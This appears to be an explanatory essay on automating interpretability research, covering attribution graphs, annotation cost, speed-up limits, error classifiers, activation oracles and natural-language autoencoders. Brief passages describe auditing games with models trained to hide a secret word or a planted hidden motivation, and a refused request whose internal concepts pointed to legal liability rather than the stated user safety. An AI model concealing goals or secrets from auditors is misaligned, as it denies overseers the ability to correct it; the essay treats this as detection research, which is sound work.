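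Addition is the best-studied example. Kantamneni and Tegmark had earlier presented evidence that language models represent numbers on a helix, a spiral that tracks both size and repeating properties such as the last digit, and add them using a form of trigonometry. Attribution graphs of addition show "lookup table" features, such as one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, rather than a helix. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures, because training rewards them for preserving information but not its geometry.

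The lookup features are not necessarily an illusion, though. The input to a feature is a sum of separate contributions, so for any feature that reads two numbers directly,

f(1 + 4) + f(2 + 3) = f(1 + 3) + f(2 + 4)

where f is the input before the threshold. Both sides contain the same four contributions. If the feature is active on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, at least one term on the right must also be above the threshold, even though those sums are 4 and 6. No feature can therefore detect "the sum is 5" in a single step, and something like a lookup table has to come in between. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the same limit applies to the model's own neurons. They also found features, such as one for numbers beginning with 95, that the trigonometric account doesn't describe. Both accounts may be partly right, but a person who read only graphs would never arrive at the helix.

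One way to get from a log to a rule is to look at connections that don't depend on the prompt. The part of an edge's linear weight that runs directly through the residual stream is the same on every prompt, and is called the virtual weight. Many of these weights are meaningless, because millions of features share one residual stream and overlap by accident. In the 18-layer model, even among the very largest positive weights, a significant proportion joined features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens of text. Ameisen and colleagues filter them by multiplying each weight V by a measure of how often the two features are active together:

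filtered weight = V × E[aₛ · aₜ] / E[aₜ]

Here aₛ and aₜ are the activations of the source and target features, and E is the average over a large amount of text. For a feature that favours naming a game, this filter removed many unrelated connections and kept sensible ones. But if one feature always suppresses another, the two are never active together, so their filtered weight is zero. The filter therefore removes the kind of connection that explains why "can't answer" features stay inactive. It also leaves out connections through attention.

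Prompt-independent connections were easiest to understand when the researchers could restrict the analysis to a narrow subject. Among features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 two-digit addition problems, most connections made sense. For example, features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" both fed features for numbers ending in 5. Outside arithmetic, the researchers found prompt-independent connections mostly hard to understand.

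Lindsey and colleagues suggest merging graphs from many prompts. *ADAG* already does something like this for a set of prompts that a person supplies. Goodfire is trying something more radical, splitting up the model's own weights instead of training a separate model to stand in for it. During training, software removes the pieces whose removal would do the most damage, and the rest must still reproduce the model's behaviour. This should make it harder for the pieces to imitate the model through a different mechanism, and Goodfire hopes they will together describe the general algorithm.

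### Failures that tireless software could fix

Many of the failures were arguably the reader's. Ameisen and colleagues list the complexity of the graphs as a separate limitation. They also say their interpretations of features are usually much too coarse to explain exactly when the features are active. A label such as "harmful request" may cover many features with different functions, so a graph that seemed to explain nothing might have made sense with more precise labels. Software could write such labels by testing every feature on thousands of inputs.

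An investigation can still succeed when its graph fails. The original graph for the World War II question left out the deciding step, but the researchers went on to find three "correct answer" features and used interventions to show that these mattered, months before anyone could trace the attention behind them. An agent could make that extra effort on every prompt. It could also test attention heads directly, as the agents in *Mechanist* did when they found heads that affect how a model handles false beliefs. Doing so would give up some of the advantage of a graph, which is that nobody has to guess where to look, but software can test guesses with little effort.

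Instant reading would not fix failures that the reader didn't cause. If the reader caused a share f of the failures, perfect and instant reading would raise the success rate from 25% to 25% + 75% × f. The share of prompts with a satisfying account would reach 50% if f were one third, but only about 33% if f were one tenth.

Nobody seems to have published a value for f, or a new estimate of the success rate since attention tracing became available. The closest work is *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), which examines 57 wrong answers that models gave on tests of instruction following, coding and mathematics. It analyses the attribution graphs of 23 of them in detail, but 23 is not a count of satisfying explanations. No single structural property of the graphs separated the mistakes into clear types, so software probably can't diagnose a mistake from the shape of its graph alone.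 Estimating f would require a set of failed graphs with a recorded reason for each failure.

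## Has automation been shown to save researchers' time?

Nobody appears to have timed researchers explaining a model's answers with and without automatic tools, so there is no direct evidence that the tools save time. The indirect evidence is mixed. Software can now label and group a graph's nodes for a few cents, and one team used such software to search 1,000 graphs, far more than people could have read by hand. But a person still has to trace and test the mechanism, and checking the software's work takes time.

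### What a convincing trial would need

A convincing trial would give several researchers the same kind of question, such as why a model gave a particular wrong answer. Each researcher would answer some questions with the automatic labels and others without them, in random order. The organisers would check every explanation, because a tool can make people faster just by offering a plausible explanation that they accept too early.

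In their joint post, Lindsey and colleagues asked how to measure the time from noticing a behaviour to validating an explanation, and proposed "auditing games for model biology". The organisers of an auditing game plant something in a model, such as a secret word, so they know the right answer and can compare tools by how much they speed up the search. A game about mechanisms would be harder to set up, because planting a secret is easier than controlling the steps by which a large model uses it.

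Small trials of this type are feasible. *Graphectory Viewer* (2026) tested a tool for inspecting the logs of AI coding agents. Five people each did five tasks with an ordinary command-line viewer, then did the same tasks on different logs with the new tool. They had ten minutes for each set. With the new tool they got 21 of 25 answers right, and three of them finished in five to eight minutes. Everyone used the new tool second, so practice may have helped, but a trial of attribution graphs could avoid this by varying the order.

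The closest tests of this in interpretability use an agent in place of the researcher. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) scores a tool by how much it improves an agent's predictions of a model's behaviour. The test includes the comparison group that studies of graph labelling lack, but it measures accuracy instead of a person's time. The paper also warns that results on planted behaviours may not carry over to behaviours that arise naturally.

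### What it costs to annotate a graph

Patel and colleagues report that their pipeline, which uses GPT-5 mini to label and group features, costs about $0.05 for a graph of 40 to 80 features, with 34,000 input tokens and 13,000 output tokens. A graph of about 585 features cost about $0.60, with 728,000 input tokens and 214,000 output tokens. Both graphs cost roughly a tenth of a cent per feature.

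For comparison, 90 minutes of a researcher's time would cost $75 at an illustrative $50 an hour. But the researcher ends up with an overall picture of how the model reached its answer, while the pipeline produces named groups that someone still has to turn into an explanation. Patel and colleagues did not measure how long that takes, or whether it is quicker than starting from an unlabelled graph.

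### Searching 1,000 graphs for something interesting

When annotation takes little human time, software can also scan many graphs and leave only the promising ones for a person to read. Patel and colleagues tried this on 1,000 Wikipedia passages, each cut off mid-sentence. They kept only cases where Gemma-2 2B's first choice for the next word was correct but had a probability of at most 0.8, which removed the most predictable completions. They also excluded words such as "the" and "of".

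After the pipeline had annotated the graphs, GPT-5.4 read each graph's groups and a sample of its feature descriptions. It scored each graph from 1 to 10 on five qualities, including hidden intermediate steps, competing answers and mechanisms that a knowledgeable person would not expect. Patel and colleagues used the scores to choose ten graphs for human review and found two of them interesting.

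The first graph came from the text "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", which Gemma continued with "Fork". Many of the active features concerned rivers and streams, although the text doesn't mention water. When Gemma kept writing, it produced "Fork of the Flathead River". Patel and colleagues suggest that Gemma was planning ahead, as Claude did when it chose "rabbit" before writing its line of verse. A simpler possibility is that the river features reflect the context, since highways often follow rivers and "North Fork" is a common kind of river name. Suppressing those features and observing what Gemma wrote next would help settle this, but the paper reports no interventions on either graph.

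The second came from the prompt "Internationally, La Maison en Petits Cubes won the Academy Award for Best", which Gemma continued with "Animated". Its other likely answers were also award categories, and the graph had a separate group for each, such as animation and documentary. This suggests that Gemma was promoting several answers in parallel. That is perhaps not surprising, since something in the model has to raise the probability of each likely answer.

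The yield of two in ten is not comparable with Anthropic's estimate that a quarter of prompts gave satisfying insight. Anthropic's researchers chose their own prompts and judged whether they had understood the answer, whereas Patel and colleagues started from largely random text and looked for anything notable. Ten graphs is also a tiny sample, and if GPT-5.4 had picked many more in the same way, the share of interesting ones could plausibly have been anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

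It is also unclear whether the filter helped. Nobody read ten of the 990 rejected graphs at random for comparison, so a person choosing at random might have found two interesting ones too. In that case the filter saved no time, but if only one graph in 500 is interesting, it saved hundreds of hours. The filter could also have missed many good graphs, because GPT-5.4 relied on the pipeline's labels. On addition problems, those labels almost never described a step in the calculation, so a graph showing an unusual way of adding would probably have scored low.

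### The limit on any speed-up

Suppose, purely for illustration, that labelling and grouping take 70% of a researcher's hours on a graph, and that tracing the paths and validating the explanation take the other 30%. If software did the first part instantly and perfectly, the work would still take 30% as long as before, so it would be at most 1/0.3 = 3.3 times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law:

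speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/s)

Here f is the share of the work that the software takes over, and s is how many times faster the software makes that share. If f is 0.7, making labelling and grouping ten times faster gives an overall speed-up of 2.7, and making them infinitely fast gives only 3.3. Nobody has measured f, and the result depends heavily on it. The maximum speed-up is 2 if f is 0.5 and 10 if f is 0.9.

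This limit applies to tools that only label and group. Agents that also run interventions would raise f. If they halved the remaining 30%, the limit would rise to 6.7.

### Checking as the new cost

The calculation assumes that the researcher accepts the labels without checking them. Checking should take less time than labelling from scratch, but there is more to check, because when Patel and colleagues' pipeline processed a whole graph, it grouped about six times as many features as people did.

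The next table continues the illustration with a graph that takes three hours by hand, including validation. Labelling and grouping take 126 minutes, and the remaining work takes 54. Each check takes one minute, and the feature counts are the pipeline's averages.

| What the researcher checks | Features | Total time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 54 minutes | 3.3 |
| Groups made from the 50 most influential features | 27 | 81 minutes | 2.2 |
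| Groups made from the 100 most influential features | 49 | 103 minutes | 1.7 |
| Groups made from the whole graph | 208 | 262 minutes | 0.7 (slower than by hand) |

A researcher who wants to save time would therefore do better with a short list of groups than a complete one, though a short list leaves more out. On the Dallas prompt, Birardi and Paulo's automatic groups contained 458 features and had a completeness score of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53. The 21 features a person had chosen scored 0.70 and 0.30, respectively. The automatic groups cover more of the model's calculation but contain about 22 times as many features to check.

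Researchers can avoid checking every feature by testing a whole group with a single intervention. An agent could run the intervention, though it tests the group's overall role and not each label. Researchers could also check a random sample of the labels, since detection scores are too unstable to guide which ones to check.

Some evidence from outside interpretability suggests that checking AI output becomes a burden. In *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026), twelve applied AI researchers worked in teams of four to produce an empirical paper with AI assistants. They found the assistants useful for reviewing literature and carrying out already specified plans, but struggled to absorb, verify and combine the output before the deadline. The study was a small pilot, and no team worked without AI, so it can't show whether the assistants saved time overall.

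### Graphs that nobody reads

Some uses of attribution graphs avoid the limit on human analysis time because they don't require a person to understand each graph. In the best-developed example, *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to detect mistakes in a model's written reasoning from the structure of its graphs.

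Llama 3.1 8B solved problems step by step, and software built one attribution graph for each step using per-layer transcoders. After pruning, software reduced each graph to a list of numbers, such as how many features remained, how active and influential they were, which layers they were in and how densely they were connected. A classifier learned from labelled examples which combinations of these numbers go with a wrong step. A program labelled the steps in arithmetic and true-or-false logic problems. For GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, a larger Llama model labelled each step and people reviewed a substantial share of the labels.

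The table gives the classifier's AUROC, the percent chance that it rates a random wrong step as more suspicious than a random correct one. Guessing would score 50. The other methods used the model's output probabilities or its activations.

| Task | Graph classifier | Best other method | Correct steps flagged when the classifier catches 95% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 92.5 | 76.5 | 37% |
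| True-or-false logic | 75.9 | 58.8 | 79% |
| School problems (GSM8K) | 70.2 | 62.6 | 80% |

The graphs clearly contain information about errors that the other methods missed. But the results in the last column would be a problem for anyone using the classifier to decide what to read. Only 0.2% of the logic steps were wrong, so 10,000 steps would contain about 20 errors. To catch 19 of them, the classifier would also flag about 7,900 correct steps.

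The classifier also needs training on each kind of task. After training on arithmetic alone, it scored 57.0 on the school problems, worse than a simple method based on output probabilities. After training on the school problems alone, it scored 45.8 on logic, which is worse than guessing. Training on all three tasks together fixed most of this, but a researcher would still need labelled mistakes of the right kind. Where those labels are easy to get, as in arithmetic, there is usually an easier way to check the answer. Zhao and colleagues describe the method as too computationally intensive for practical use and present it as a scientific instrument.

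Detecting an error doesn't identify its cause. In one case, Llama had to calculate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It correctly added 5 and 9, but then multiplied the sum by 7 before adding the other 7. The classifier flagged this step, and the researchers traced the signal to a last-layer feature associated with multiplication. When they set that feature to zero, Llama added first and got the right answer, 147. The classifier narrowed the search, but people still had to interpret the feature and choose the experiment.

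The shape of the graph mattered less to the classifier than the statistics on feature activity and influence. Removing all the measures of how nodes were connected lowered the arithmetic score from 92.5 to 90.9, while removing those statistics lowered it to 88.3. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* found that no single structural property separates mistakes into types. The classifier's success is compatible with that finding because Zhao and colleagues combined many measures and predicted only whether a step was wrong.

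### Long texts and many prompts

Annotation is cheap enough that a researcher could label a graph for every token of a long answer. At $0.60 or more per graph, annotating the graphs for a 1,000-token answer would cost at least $600. The researcher would then have 1,000 annotated graphs and no established way to combine them into one explanation.

Lindsey and colleagues list long texts as an open problem. They ask what a graph would look like for thousands or hundreds of thousands of tokens, and whether a few positions would dominate it or the calculation would be spread across many. Software could reduce reading time by directing a person to the dominant positions, but if the calculation is spread out, there may be no short version to read. Zhao and colleagues reduced the number of graphs by building one per reasoning step instead of one per token, though their classification did not require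 connecting the steps into a single account.

Goodfire's study of the "greater-than" behaviour in GPT-2, which Lindsey and colleagues summarise, shows why it would help to merge graphs from different prompts. In the graph for "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", one feature was active only when the year ended in a number close to 11, and it favoured larger numbers. Other features favoured large numbers whatever the year, and one favoured even numbers after odd years, which doesn't help with the task. A reader would not learn from this graph alone how GPT-2 handles 1760. Goodfire's researchers suggested that studying a family of graphs for different years might give a more general picture.

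Software can match individual features across graphs by their index numbers. Groups are harder to match, because the pipeline names them separately for each graph. In Patel and colleagues' test on about 200 addition problems, the 1,885 groups had 649 different names. Some of the names should differ, since the problems contain different digits, but a program that merged groups by name would probably miss many matches. *ADAG* avoids this by naming its clusters only after combining the prompts.

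### Describing activations directly in words

Another approach skips the graph and trains a language model to describe activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) inserted a model's activations into a fine-tuned copy of it, along with a question such as whether the text has a positive sentiment. The copy, called an oracle, answers in ordinary language. Training one for an open model with 8 billion parameters took 10 hours on one H100 GPU, compared with an estimated 210 hours for a cross-layer transcoder on a smaller model.

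Karvonen and colleagues tested oracles on models that had learned to hide a secret word, the same kind of task that Tan and colleagues gave their graph-reading agents. From a single question, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method, so it was still usually wrong. Karvonen and colleagues write that it often guesses incorrectly and was not trained to express uncertainty, so a confident answer may be wrong.

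Oracles are also hard to evaluate. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) explains that an oracle can sometimes reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that text alone. Someone could then mistake an answer inferred from the text for a discovery about the model's internal state.

Researchers who use an oracle give up information about the mechanism. On the Dallas prompt, an oracle might report that the activations at the end of the sentence contain information about Texas, but it could not show whether Texas led to "Austin" or whether the model relied on the shortcut from Dallas. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that, unlike circuit analysis, their method doesn't let researchers examine the steps or test a hypothesis through targeted interventions.

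*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi et al., 2025) describes an encoder that reduces each token's activations to 16 concepts from a dictionary of 32,768, and a decoder that answers questions using only those concepts. A person can therefore look up the concepts behind any answer. When Llama refused 50 harmful requests, it usually cited the user's safety, but the decoder named legal liability about half the time. In 48 of the 50 cases, the description of one of the most active concepts mentioned legal or formal contexts.

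That agreement is weaker than it sounds, because the same description also covers full stops and references to future events. The list of concepts can also reduce accuracy. For one type of jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards), the decoder recognised the harmful request more than three times as often when Huang and colleagues removed the list. The list makes an answer easier to check but, like an oracle's answer, doesn't show how one concept led to another.

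Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a third version, which trains one model to describe an activation and another to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. The closer the reconstruction, the better the description. Anthropic tested these descriptions in an auditing game with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had a hidden motivation. Without access to the training data that caused the motivation, the auditor found it 12% to 15% of the time with the descriptions and less than 3% of the time without them, even with other interpretability tools. Graph labelling needs this kind of comparison, but the auditor here was an AI agent, and the test measured how often it succeeded, not how many hours the work took.

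The descriptions can also include made-up details. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, the paper behind the announcement, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) returned to the poem about the carrot and the rabbit, this time with Claude Opus 4.6. The descriptions at the line break mentioned a rabbit, which fits a plan to end on that word, but one also quoted a sentence about a white jacket that was not in the prompt. The researchers replaced the rabbit theme in the description with a mouse, converted the change back into activations and added it to Claude. This changed the rhyme about half the time.

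Because of such inventions, Anthropic's researchers read the descriptions for recurring themes and check important conclusions by other means. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use attribution graphs as one of these checks. Anthropic said in its May 2026 announcement that trained researchers still need to interpret the output of tools like attribution graphs carefully, so checking a quick description may still require slow analysis of a graph.
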